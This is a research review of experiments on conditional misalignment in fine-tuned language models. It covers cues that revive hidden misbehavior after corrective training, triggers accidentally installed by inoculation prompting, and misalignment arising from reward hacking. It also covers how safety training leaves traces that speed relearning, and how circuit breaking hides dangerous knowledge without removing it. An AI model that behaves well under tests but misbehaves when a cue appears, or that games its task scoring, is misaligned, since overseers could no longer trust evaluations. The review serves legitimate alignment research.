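A developer whose model has become misaligned can train it further on good examples and test it again. If the model passes, the training may have removed the misalignment, or the test may no longer bring it out. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for misalignment that such a test would miss. To do this, they added cues that resembled the original bad examples. They tried correcting models after the bad training, diluting the bad examples with good ones, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behavior looked acceptable. Each approach produced some models that behaved well on the usual questions but misbehaved when a cue was present.

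### Good examples after bad ones

Dubiński and colleagues ran the test closest to ordinary corrective training. They started with GPT-4o models fine-tuned on insecure code, as in the original emergent misalignment experiment, then fine-tuned them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chats in which an assistant gave helpful, harmless answers. They asked the models the eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a system prompt instructing the model to write its answer inside a Python string. That prompt doesn't mention harm or security, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers when it was used.

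With the coding prompt, 0.41 percent of answers were misaligned after 10,000 good examples, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The effect is very small, at about ten misaligned answers in 2,400 (100 for each of the eight questions in each of three training runs), compared with about one without the prompt. But the pattern recurred in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after as many as 43,000 good examples, and with good examples from another source, so it is probably not due to chance.

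The experiment lacks a control model that was trained on the 10,000 good examples but never on the insecure code. Any fine-tuning might produce a few odd answers under an unusual prompt, and the rates here are low enough that a few such answers would noticeably change the result.

### Good and bad examples together

Bad examples in real training data are usually mixed with many more good ones. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training models on a mix of insecure code and good chats. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code. With the coding prompt, the rate reached 22.3 percent when 20 percent of the examples were insecure code and 25.0 percent when 90 percent were. GPT-4.1 stayed below 2.1 percent without the prompt, but with it reached 31.2 and 43.3 percent for the same two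 mixtures.

More bad data did not always produce more misalignment. When the team asked GPT-4o for its one wish, for example, misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of bad data and then declined, and extra training runs confirmed the decline. Ordinary user requests can also act as cues. After DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on good chats mixed with bad security advice, the request "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" was enough to bring out misaligned answers.

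In another experiment, the good and bad examples differed only in subject. The team fine-tuned models on recipes, a fifth of them for fish or seafood dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent were when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The team excluded answers that were themselves recipes, so the model was doing more than repeating its training examples. GPT-4.1's misalignment was less confined to the subject, and it also gave misaligned answers to several questions unrelated to the sea.

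In this dataset, every fish recipe contained poison and no other recipe did, so a model that behaves badly only around fish has fitted the data correctly. This can happen without any hidden general tendency to behave badly. But the bad behavior also spread from cooking to other topics when fish came up, and that does need an explanation.

### How much the cue adds

Dubiński and colleagues suggest splitting the effect of fine-tuning into an unconditional part and a part that depends on context. On the log-odds scale, the split is

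$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = u + c\,z,$$

where $p$ is the rate of misaligned answers and $z$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. The number $u$ measures misalignment without the cue, and $c$ is how much the cue adds. The table applies this to their figures for GPT-4o.

| Training | Without cue | With cue | $u$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| 90% insecure code mixed with 10% good chats | under 0.4% | 25.0% | below −5.5 | above 4.4 |
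| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | about 0.04% | 0.41% | −7.8 | 2.3 |

The cue already had a large effect before any correction. Good chats given afterwards lowered $u$ enormously and left $c$ about where it was. If corrective training had buffered the model against the cue, $c$ should have fallen. If it had mainly pushed a general misalignment behind the cue, the rate without the cue should have fallen much further than the rate with it, and $c$ should have risen. Neither happened, as far as such small numbers can show. (The figures in the first row come from the original experiment, whose coding cues were somewhat different. Dubiński and colleagues also give 0.1 percent as the uncued rate for one corrected model, which would make $c$ about 1.4.)

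By contrast, mixing the data more than doubled $c$. In a mixed set, the assistant responds to requests for code with sabotage and helps with everything else, so a model that learns to tell the two kinds of request apart predicts the training data better. Chats that come afterwards contain no code, so training on them does less to strengthen this distinction.

### Making the bad behavior look acceptable

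In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code that the user had requested for a security course, which had seemed to prevent broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested this again by adding similar classroom language to the evaluation questions. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time with the classroom language and almost never without it. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed near zero either way. But GPT-4o fine-tuned on the same educational data reached only 0.3 percent with the classroom language, so the same training can leave a clear conditional effect in one model and almost none in a closely related one.

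Anthropic describes inoculation prompting as a method that explicitly requests the unwanted behavior in the training prompts, then leaves the request out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a simple demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*, where every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Some models were trained with the added prompt "You always speak in Spanish". When the instruction was later left out, these models answered in English, often in capitals. They had learned the capitals as a general habit and the Spanish as a response to the instruction.

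Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the behavior less surprising. Suppose a model chooses between a good and a bad answer and gives the bad one probability $p$. Training on the bad answer pushes the model toward it in proportion to $1-p$. Without an instruction, $p$ might be 0.01 and the push 0.99. If an instruction to misbehave raises $p$ to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, which puts much less pressure on the model's general character to change.

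The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. A longer instruction saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error also did so, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports the same effect in three smaller models, where a strong instruction cut misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent.

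### Prompts that bring it back

Inoculated models can still misbehave when given certain prompts. Tan and colleagues were surprised to find that the prompt "You write secure code" brought misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result in GPT-4.1 with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

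Their most extreme case used 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions asked for replies in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when asked its name and told to reply in that format. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most training runs. When the team restored the instruction, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Some also did so under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

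In the control models, which were trained without inoculation, adding the same instruction lowered the rate from 31 percent to zero. The instruction therefore had no natural tendency to elicit the Hitler persona. Inoculation training created the link between the two and so installed a trigger, wherever the persona itself came from. The result also depended heavily on wording. With another inoculation instruction, about imitating a well-known person of the twentieth century, the persona returned only when the test prompt was very close to the original.

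It is hard to guess from a prompt's wording whether it will bring out misalignment. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated two Qwen models against harmful advice. They then measured how closely each model's activations just before it answered under a test prompt matched those from the inoculated training examples. In the smaller model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how much misalignment a prompt brought out, compared with 0.67 for similarity in meaning between the prompts' texts. When the inoculated trait was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24.

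A prompt seems to elicit misbehavior when it puts the model in a state like the one it was in during training, even if the words are different. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether this similarity causes the misbehavior by altering the activations. In one of their main comparisons, the smaller model was misaligned 1.2 percent of the time by default and 48.1 percent under the inoculation prompt. That prompt told the model to be malicious, so some of the difference may come from the model following instructions.

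An instruction can have this effect without describing the bad behavior. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that a fixed, arbitrary prompt during training can keep a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent, because the model has learned the trait together with the prompt. Part of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from testing the model in a different context from training.

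That can't be the whole explanation, because inoculation sometimes helps even when its own prompt is present. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection persists in this case. Dubiński and colleagues' tests on DeepSeek-V3.1 also suggest this. They trained the model to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with and without an inoculation prompt, and tested both versions with the prompt. The versions trained without it were misaligned 17.9 to 24.9 percent of the time, compared with at most 8.7 percent for the inoculated versions.

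### Training on the model's own answers

Most of these experiments use off-policy training, in which a model learns from text it didn't write. In on-policy training, such as reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. If the model wrote an answer under the inoculation prompt, the prompt should already account for that answer, so learning from it should require less change to the model.

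Dubiński and colleagues tested this with the false trivia answers. They had each model write such answers under the inoculation prompt, then trained it on either its own answers or another model's. The table shows the percentage of answers to the eight standard questions that were misaligned when the inoculation prompt was present.

| Model | Trained on its own answers | Trained on another model's |
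|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.6 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.1 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.1 | 16.1 |

On-policy training helped DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-4.1 somewhat and Qwen hardly at all. GPT-4.1 had a shorter inoculation prompt, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others. With the educational insecure code, GPT-4.1 had been misaligned 8.0 percent of the time under the classroom wrapper, and training on its own code reduced this to zero.

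Including written reasoning in the training answers also had an uneven effect. It cut DeepSeek's rate under the inoculation prompt from 18.4 to 3.1 percent but left Qwen's at 17.0 percent. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works as a longer inoculation, since it often explains that the user wants a wrong answer. But even empty reasoning tags lowered DeepSeek's rate to 6.3 percent, so the content of the reasoning can't account for all of the improvement.

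### After reward hacking

Much more misalignment remained when MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied standard safety training to a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of its programming tasks. The model had become broadly misaligned as it learned to do this during reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, RLHF on chat-like prompts then eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task instead of just answering a question.

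The 70 percent is the worst result among several tests, but it is still far worse than the handful of bad answers left in GPT-4o. The kind of test may explain some of the difference. Training on good chats may teach a model to answer questions well, even when a question is wrapped in a coding template. An agentic task is less like anything in the safety training and more like the tasks on which the model learned to cheat. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists more diverse safety training among the remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues, which fits this explanation.

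Inoculation prompting worked too, reducing misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in their setting, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Other groups have had mixed results. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) rewarded Llama-3.3-70B for passing programming tests that were deliberately wrong. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same on misalignment as models that never cheated. According to Jose and Stastny, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation in its models. Misalignment was rare in those models and the margins of error were wide, so there may have been too little of it for a benefit to show.

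### A cue from good training

Fine-tuning can also produce misalignment that depends on context in a model with no earlier misalignment. In a small experiment posted in August 2026, a single researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 good chats of the kind Dubiński and colleagues had used. Qwen's software automatically added a default system prompt to every example, identifying the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. After fine-tuning, about 5 percent of answers were misaligned when the prompt contained that statement and 1 to 2 percent when it did not. The original model gave no misaligned answers in either case.

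The result held in three training runs, but it is fragile. Almost all of the gap came from 18 questions the researcher wrote, with almost no gap on the eight standard questions. The statement also made the fine-tuned model's answers less coherent. The effect may have arisen because the good chats contained some poor advice, or because fine-tuning weakened some of Qwen's safety training. Either way, the experiment is roughly the control that the GPT-4o experiment lacked, though in a different model, and it suggests that a cue can acquire an effect from the corrective data itself.

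### Hidden, or learned for the context?

Conditional misalignment may arise because narrow fine-tuning gives a model a general disposition to misbehave, which corrective training then hides in the contexts it includes. This would resemble canalization. Alternatively, the model may have learned different behavior for different contexts from the start, and corrective training may have reduced misbehavior without changing the contexts where it was most likely.

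The GPT-4o figures favor context-specific learning, since the coding cue had about as much effect after correction as before it. In the recipe and inoculation experiments, too, a feature of the prompt reliably accompanied the bad behavior in the training data, so a conditional habit was the natural thing to learn. But the right cue brought out broad misbehavior, including bad answers about money, marriage and politics, much like those of an ordinary emergently misaligned model. There is also some evidence of a general internal change, since the toxic persona feature in OpenAI's experiments became more active with amounts of bad data too small to cause visible misbehavior.

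In either case, a cue doesn't change the model's weights, so the model must already have been capable of any behavior the cue brings out. Conditional misalignment is therefore a clearer example of release than behavior that appears after further fine-tuning. However, the disposition came from the bad examples, and in the inoculation experiments the training meant to prevent misalignment also created the trigger.

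MacDiarmid and colleagues' result fits both interpretations, because the agentic tasks were both unlike the safety training and like the training that caused the problem. A better test would vary these two factors separately. Researchers could fine-tune a model on insecure code, correct it with chats, and then ask their questions in a coding template and in another form equally unlike the chats, such as a legal contract. If the correction had hidden a general disposition, misalignment should appear in both forms, since the chats included neither. If the model had learned to misbehave around code, misalignment should appear only in the coding template.

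Researchers should also run the same prompts before the correction, and on a model that received only the good chats. If a contract made no difference before the correction but brought out misalignment afterwards, and only in the model trained on insecure code, that would be good evidence that the correction had hidden something. Researchers could also vary the format of the insecure examples so that no feature of the prompt predicted them. Conditional misalignment should then largely disappear if it arises because the model learned the context, but persist in contexts far from the corrective chats if it arises because the correction covered it incompletely.

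## Do models that behave alike respond differently to the same later training?

A model that developers have corrected may pass every test that a model with no bad history passes. The most direct way to find out whether the two still differ is to check that they behave alike and then give both the same further training. If one changes more than the other, they must have already differed in some way that the behavioral test missed, because the training was the same. A claim of retention needs this kind of evidence because it is a claim that a disposition existed before the stress.

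However, this design may not distinguish a model that is already inclined to misbehave from one that only learns to misbehave quickly.

### Harmful examples before safety training

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, ran this test on Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts, each with a safe reply and a harmful one. They trained one copy of each model only on the safe replies, and another on the harmful replies first and then on the same safe ones. They repeated the procedure three times for each size.

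Both kinds of model then refused almost all of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. The directly trained models gave harmful answers to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 percent of them, from the smallest size to the largest, and the previously exposed models to 0.4, 0.0 and 0.0 percent. Next, the team trained both kinds on up to 1,000 harmful replies. If $R(q)$ is the percentage of requests that a model answers harmfully after $q$ of these examples, the excess susceptibility of the exposed model is

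$$H(q) = \big[R_{\text{exposed}}(q) - R_{\text{exposed}}(0)\big] - \big[R_{\text{direct}}(q) - R_{\text{direct}}(0)\big].$$

After 200 examples, the exposed 4B model had risen from 0.0 to 44.8 percent and the directly trained one from 0.2 to 32.9 percent, so $H(200)$ was 12.1 percentage points.

| Harmful examples $q$ | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +6.7 | +12.1 | +4.1 |
| 400 | +4.4 | +10.0 | +3.6 |
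| 600 | +6.9 | +7.4 | +3.4 |
| 800 | +7.0 | 0.0 | +5.0 |
| 1,000 | +2.7 | +0.5 | +5.7 |

The early gaps in the two smaller models are large compared with the variation between runs. In the 7B model, the rates after 200 examples varied by 7 or 8 points from run to run, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance, although the gap was positive at every dose.

Most of the misbehavior did not depend on the earlier exposure. After 200 examples, the exposed model's excess over the directly trained models, which had no such exposure, was about a quarter of its total rise at the two smaller sizes and about a twelfth at the largest. The directly trained models had the same pretraining, so they can't serve as a control without the disposition. The experiment therefore can't show how much of their rise came from releasing an existing disposition and how much from installing a new one.

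Yang and colleagues deliberately trained the exposed models on harmful examples, then gave them only light safety training. The safety training used 64 examples per weight update and the harmful training used four, so 1,000 safe examples produced about 16 updates and 1,000 harmful ones produced 250. It would be surprising if 16 updates had erased all the effects of the earlier 250. The harmful replies in the last phase also seem to be the ones the exposed models had already seen, so these models may have been recalling particular texts. Training another pair of models with 1,000 harmless examples in place of the first harmful ones would show how much of the effect comes from extra training of any kind.

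The two kinds of model may also have started out unequal. A model that gives no harmful answers in 960 attempts could have a true rate of 0.3 percent or 0.001 percent. The test can't tell these rates apart, but they differ by 5.7 on the log-odds scale. The exposed models may have been closer to the edge of the safety basin. That would still be a hidden effect of their history, but it would mean that their margin of refusal was thinner, not necessarily that their pull toward harm was stronger.

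### Hazardous words behind a refusal

Yang and colleagues also looked for internal differences between the models before the second round of harmful training. A language model's last step turns its activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The team applied this step to activations from earlier layers by using a Jacobian lens, which approximates the later layers. This gave them the 20 highest-scoring tokens at a given layer and point in the reply. They examined four points in the reply to each of 800 requests covering eight kinds of hazard.

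Another language model then judged each token, seeing only the token, the request and the kind of hazard. It counted tokens that named a concrete harmful goal or a means to one, but not warnings or safeguards. Across the middle and later layers, the exposed models averaged 0.07, 0.11 and 0.07 more such tokens per list of 20, from the smallest size to the largest, or roughly one extra token in every 9 to 15 lists. The difference was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of size and hazard. It was close to zero in the first layer and reached 0.26 near the middle of the 4B model.

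For the human audit, one annotator rated 700 pairs of request and token, and a second rated 100 of the same pairs. The two agreed on 94 percent under a rule that allowed some tolerance. The first annotator confirmed 107 of the 110 tokens that the judge model had labeled explicit hazards. The judge's hazard labels therefore seem reliable, but the annotators did not check its separate labels for whether a token was a means, a goal or a warning.

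The team then used a different measure on one training run of each size. The table shows how many more hazardous tokens the exposed model had per list.

| Readout | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens fitted separately to each model | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| One lens, fitted to the original model | +0.14 | +0.30 | +0.24 |
| No allowance for later layers | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Separate lenses, top 10 tokens only | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.06 |

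Fitting the lens to different text hardly changed the result for the 4B model. The difference also appears with a single shared lens, so fitting two lenses did not cause it. But its size depends heavily on the method, and in the smallest model it disappears if the lens does not account for later layers.

In one example, the exposed 4B model refused a request while "phishing" was among its favored tokens. After training on 200 harmful examples, it used the word in a harmful answer to the same request. The researchers chose this case after seeing both the readings and the later answers, and "phishing" appeared in only five of the 72 lists of favored tokens for that request.

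A model has to recognize phishing to refuse to help with it, so access to a concept doesn't show a disposition to act on it. The readout also comes from each model's own reply, so if the exposed models tended to name the danger when they refused, that alone would make hazardous words more active in them. The readout and the excess susceptibility were both largest in the 4B model, but three model sizes are too few to show that one predicts the other.

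### Driving and rebound

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a theory of why a model's history would affect how quickly it changes. The paper defines a model's alignment score $S$ as the probability that it gives an aligned reply to a randomly chosen prompt. "Aligned" can mean anything a judge can recognize, such as a safe answer or a favorable film review.

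The theory is simplest for replies of one token. Let $a$ be the model's distribution over tokens when its reply is aligned, and $b$ its distribution when the reply is not. Its overall distribution is then $\pi = S\,a + (1-S)\,b$. A fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ on data with distribution $p$ changes the score by about

$$\Delta S = \eta\, S(1-S)\,\Big[(a-b)^\top K\,p \;-\; (a-b)^\top K\,\pi\Big].$$

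The matrix $K$ measures how much training on one token affects the model's score for another. The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which depends on whether the new data look more like the model's aligned replies or its misaligned ones. The second term, including its minus sign, is the rebound force, which pushes against whatever the model already tends to do. Dividing a small change in $S$ by $S(1-S)$ turns it into a change in log-odds, so the two forces together give the speed at which the log-odds change.

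Suppose that $K$ is the identity matrix, so that training on one token leaves the raw scores of all the others alone, and that no token is both aligned and misaligned. The rebound force is then

$$-S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j b_j^2.$$

A hypothetical model behaves well 90 percent of the time. Its aligned replies all use one token, such as "Sorry", and its misaligned replies are spread equally over ten tokens. The first sum is 1 and the second is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$, so the rebound force is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. If the aligned replies are also spread equally over ten tokens, the first sum falls to 0.1 and the force is $-0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$.

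This happens because training lowers the raw score of each token absent from the new data in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. A single refusal token with 90 percent of the probability is therefore lowered much more than each of ten refusal tokens with 9 percent. If the new data consist of the ten misaligned tokens, they directly contribute −0.1 to the change in the refusal scores relative to the misaligned scores in both models. The total change is −0.99 for the model with one refusal and −0.18 for the model with ten, so the first starts losing its good behavior 5.5 times as fast, although both models began at 90 percent.

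"Force" is a slightly misleading word, because a model does not drift without training. If someone trained the first model on its own replies, the driving force would be +0.89, but the model would not change. The formula also has no term for pretraining. In the elasticity theorem, the size of the pretraining data explains the return to earlier behavior. The rebound force depends only on the model's present distribution and on $K$, so it would be just as strong against a habit from pretraining.

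For longer replies, Huang and colleagues add up such terms over the tokens. They assume that each step is small and that $K$ stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, which they expect to hold only when the data is limited. They could not measure the forces in a real language model, so their experiments test only whether behavior changes in the direction the theory predicts.

### One refusal or many

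The worked example predicts that a model with varied refusals will keep them longer during later training. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe replies to the same harmful prompts. In the narrowest set, every reply was "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The second set used ten similar sentences. The third used safe replies written by Qwen3-8B, and the fourth used those replies rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic, witty and technical.

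The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, then trained them further on either harmful answers or the harmless Alpaca instructions. Before this further training, the models with more varied training had higher safety rates. The models with narrower training lost their safety faster, even when the researchers compared models at the same safety rate. This happened even with the Alpaca data, which has little to do with safety and should affect it only weakly.

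This is some evidence that the form of safety training affects how well it buffers a model against later changes. If both models refused equally often, a developer who tested only for refusals would have no reason to prefer the varied set.

However, the four sets differ in more than variety. A stock refusal is short, while Qwen's replies probably explain the refusal or suggest an alternative, so the third set may protect a model better because the model learns more from it. Comparing one stock sentence with ten is fairer because they are about equally long, and so is comparing Qwen's replies with the rewritten ones. The benefit of variety should also depend on $K$. If a model treats ten refusals as nearly the same sentence, training that lowers the score of one will also lower the others, and they will behave like a single token in the example.

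### Faster the second time

Huang and colleagues' theory also predicts that a model will relearn a behavior faster than it first learned it. Fine-tuning can return $S$ to its old value without restoring the distributions $a$ and $b$. Two models can then behave well equally often but differ in which good and bad replies they tend to give. If one still tends to give the replies from its earlier training, the same data will exert a stronger driving force on it.

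To test this, they trained models on safe replies for different numbers of steps, then on unsafe replies until the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its starting value. Then they trained on safe replies again. The longer the first round of safety training had been, the faster the models became safe in the last one. The same happened when they trained models to write positive or negative film reviews, and when they made models emergently misaligned, corrected them and repeated the bad training. The match was looser for misalignment, within 3 percentage points, because that test had only 44 prompts.

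This comparison avoids one weakness of the Qwen1.5 experiment because the researchers matched models at their ordinary starting rate instead of near zero. They also measured what remained of the first round. If that round had lasted 128 steps, Gemma-2-2B gave each token of the original safe replies a probability about 25 percent higher than before any safety training. The increase was 40 percent if the round had lasted 1,024 steps. In both cases, the model's safety rate was no higher than before the training. A trace also remained with misaligned replies, but it did not grow steadily with the length of the first round.

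The trace may reflect Qwen3-8B's writing style rather than safety. Qwen3-8B wrote the safe replies, and retaining its style would help the models relearn more of its text. A better test would use safe replies from a different writer in the last round. If the models still relearned faster, they would have retained something more general than a style.

### The last text before instruction training

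In these experiments, researchers first taught a model a behavior and then hid it. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave models different training histories without any harmful fine-tuning. They made several copies of OLMo-2-1B partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. They trained one copy on 500 million more tokens of ordinary web text and another on the same amount of safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of them. They then gave all the copies the same instruction training, which included examples of refusal.

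At that point, the web copy refused about 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2 percent. Both copies then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, here to make it more helpful. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers had a similar effect. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

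On the log-odds scale, DPO moved the web copy's behavior by about 1.9 and the safety copy's by about 1.4. In the one run that Lu and colleagues checked, DPO moved the weights of both copies by the same amount, so the safety copy had not simply changed less overall. Extra training text alone doesn't explain the difference either, since extra mathematical text gave no consistent protection. This is one of the better tests of buffering on a language model so far, because the two copies started with nearly the same behavior, neither started close to zero or 100 percent, and they moved by different amounts under the same DPO training.

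But both copies had the same safety training, so the protection came from the pretraining text. It was also a general reluctance to answer, because after DPO the safety copy refused more harmless requests too. A classifier that scored how harmful the answers were found at most a weak difference between the copies.

The effect also depended on how recently the model had been trained on the safety text. Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Under DPO, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the copy that got the safety text last and 35.9 points in the copy that got it first. The protection also shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller part of the model's training. It was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier pretraining, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Developers now usually train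 on trillions of tokens, so an amount this small would probably make little difference to their models.

Training on text about harm did not make this model more fragile. The safety text contained many unsafe drafts but paired them with criticism, whereas the harmful examples in the Qwen1.5 experiment trained that model to comply.

### Buffering or memory?

Canalization is supposed to favor one outcome. In Waddington's picture, development pushed to either side of a valley returns to the floor. If safety training canalized behavior in this sense, a safe model should tend to become safe again after being disturbed. Huang and colleagues found instead that safe models quickly became unsafe when trained on unsafe data, and that misaligned models quickly became well behaved when trained on benign data.

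The formula has the same symmetry. If a model is misaligned 90 percent of the time and always uses the same misaligned token, while its aligned replies are spread over ten tokens, the rebound force is +0.89. Training on safe replies also leaves traces, and in Gemma-2-2B these were larger than the traces from misaligned replies after 1,024 steps. However, the training used different data and a higher learning rate, so the sizes are not strictly comparable.

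This looks like a general memory of past training. Relearning something faster than it was first learned is called savings, and it also occurs outside safety. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tests for savings when speech models relearn a forgotten language, and tries to locate the layers responsible for the advantage.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, found that training order left lasting traces in small networks that recognize handwritten digits. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and its twin learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, using the same examples in the same sequence. After 50,000 shared updates, their accuracy differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 2.9 percent of images and their internal representations were no more alike than after 10,000. Mutlu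 also trained simple classifiers on the representations of 20 pairs that had stopped at 10,000 shared updates. With enough examples, the classifiers did almost equally well for both histories, so neither history had removed much of the information a network needed.

Earlier training can also leave visible differences. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained Mistral-7B with DPO, either at one setting throughout or at a stronger setting first. The models that started at the stronger setting did worse on logic questions, even though both groups finished at the same setting. Those models also had twice as much training, and the two groups behaved differently at the end, so the result is evidence that the training path matters but not a matched test of hidden dispositions.

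The matched-history experiments therefore support retention in the broad sense that models that behave alike can respond differently to later training. But they give little reason to think that safety training hides earlier behavior in a special way, because the experiments with film reviews and digits show much the same pattern. Safety training would have a special role only if there were an asymmetry, such as harmful training leaving a more lasting trace than equally long harmless training on similar text.

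Some of the evidence about speed may also depend on superficial features of the data. For example, the rapid realignment that Rao and colleagues first saw depended largely on the length of the safe replies. In Huang and colleagues' safety experiment, the safe and unsafe replies came from different sources and may well have differed in length. A difference in length can't by itself explain why a longer first round led to faster relearning, since every model saw the same kinds of replies. But part of what the models relearned faster could have been a habit of writing at a certain length. This is less of a concern for the film reviews, because the positive and negative ones came from the same website.

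Whether realignment works seems to vary less than how quickly it works. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that most combinations of tasks reduced emergent misalignment to nearly zero, whatever task had caused it.

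## Can a hidden tendency be removed instead of covered?

Earlier training can leave traces in a model that passes every test, so good behavior after an intervention doesn't show that the intervention removed anything. If a tendency is really gone, bringing it back should take as much training as creating it in a model that never had it. Suppose a treated model needs $n_{\text{treated}}$ bad examples to reach some fixed rate of misbehavior, and a model that never had the tendency needs $n_{\text{never}}$. What remains of the tendency then saves a fraction

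$$s = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{treated}}}{n_{\text{never}}}$$

of the work. For example, an untreated model might need 50 examples, the treated one 400 and the one that never had the tendency 1,000. The treatment has made the misbehavior eight times harder to restore, but $s$ is still 0.6, so the model has kept a good deal of what supports it. Removal predicts an $s$ of about zero.

A treatment that makes a model slow to learn anything would also lower $s$, so researchers should check that the treated model learns a harmless task at normal speed. They should also try several kinds of stress, since a treatment may block only one route back to the behavior. The main obstacle is obtaining the model that never had the tendency, because researchers usually have to pretrain it from scratch.

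### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did pretrain such models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first filtered out documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter dropped any document with enough terms from a list, which removed 8.4 percent of the main pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to restore some of the flagged documents in the last phase of training. The team then tested the models on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself.

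The filtered models knew little of this material and were slow to learn it. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas several hundred steps or fewer can undo existing safeguards added after pretraining. This fine-tuning attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could train for longer. Getting good data may be harder, since the dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

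The same study contains one of the clearest cases of release in a language model. O'Brien and colleagues treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes dangerous text. This worked about as well as filtering on plain questions. They then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles not chosen for any connection with weapons. The circuit-broken model soon recovered its knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. If the articles had taught the answers, the filtered models should have learned them too, so circuit breaking had evidently covered the knowledge without removing it.

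Filtering dangerous facts out of the training data doesn't stop a model from using them when they appear in the prompt. Filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone. But no defense worked when the model was fine-tuned and also given a helpful passage in the prompt. Adding false information to the training data did not help much, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

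Even a model that never had the knowledge can seem to recover it. One attack on the models' activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when they had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. One such trick, always choosing the longest answer, got 46 percent of the questions right on the original test.

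Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training computation and caused no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. Anthropic has also studied a way to confine such knowledge to parts of a model that a developer can switch off.

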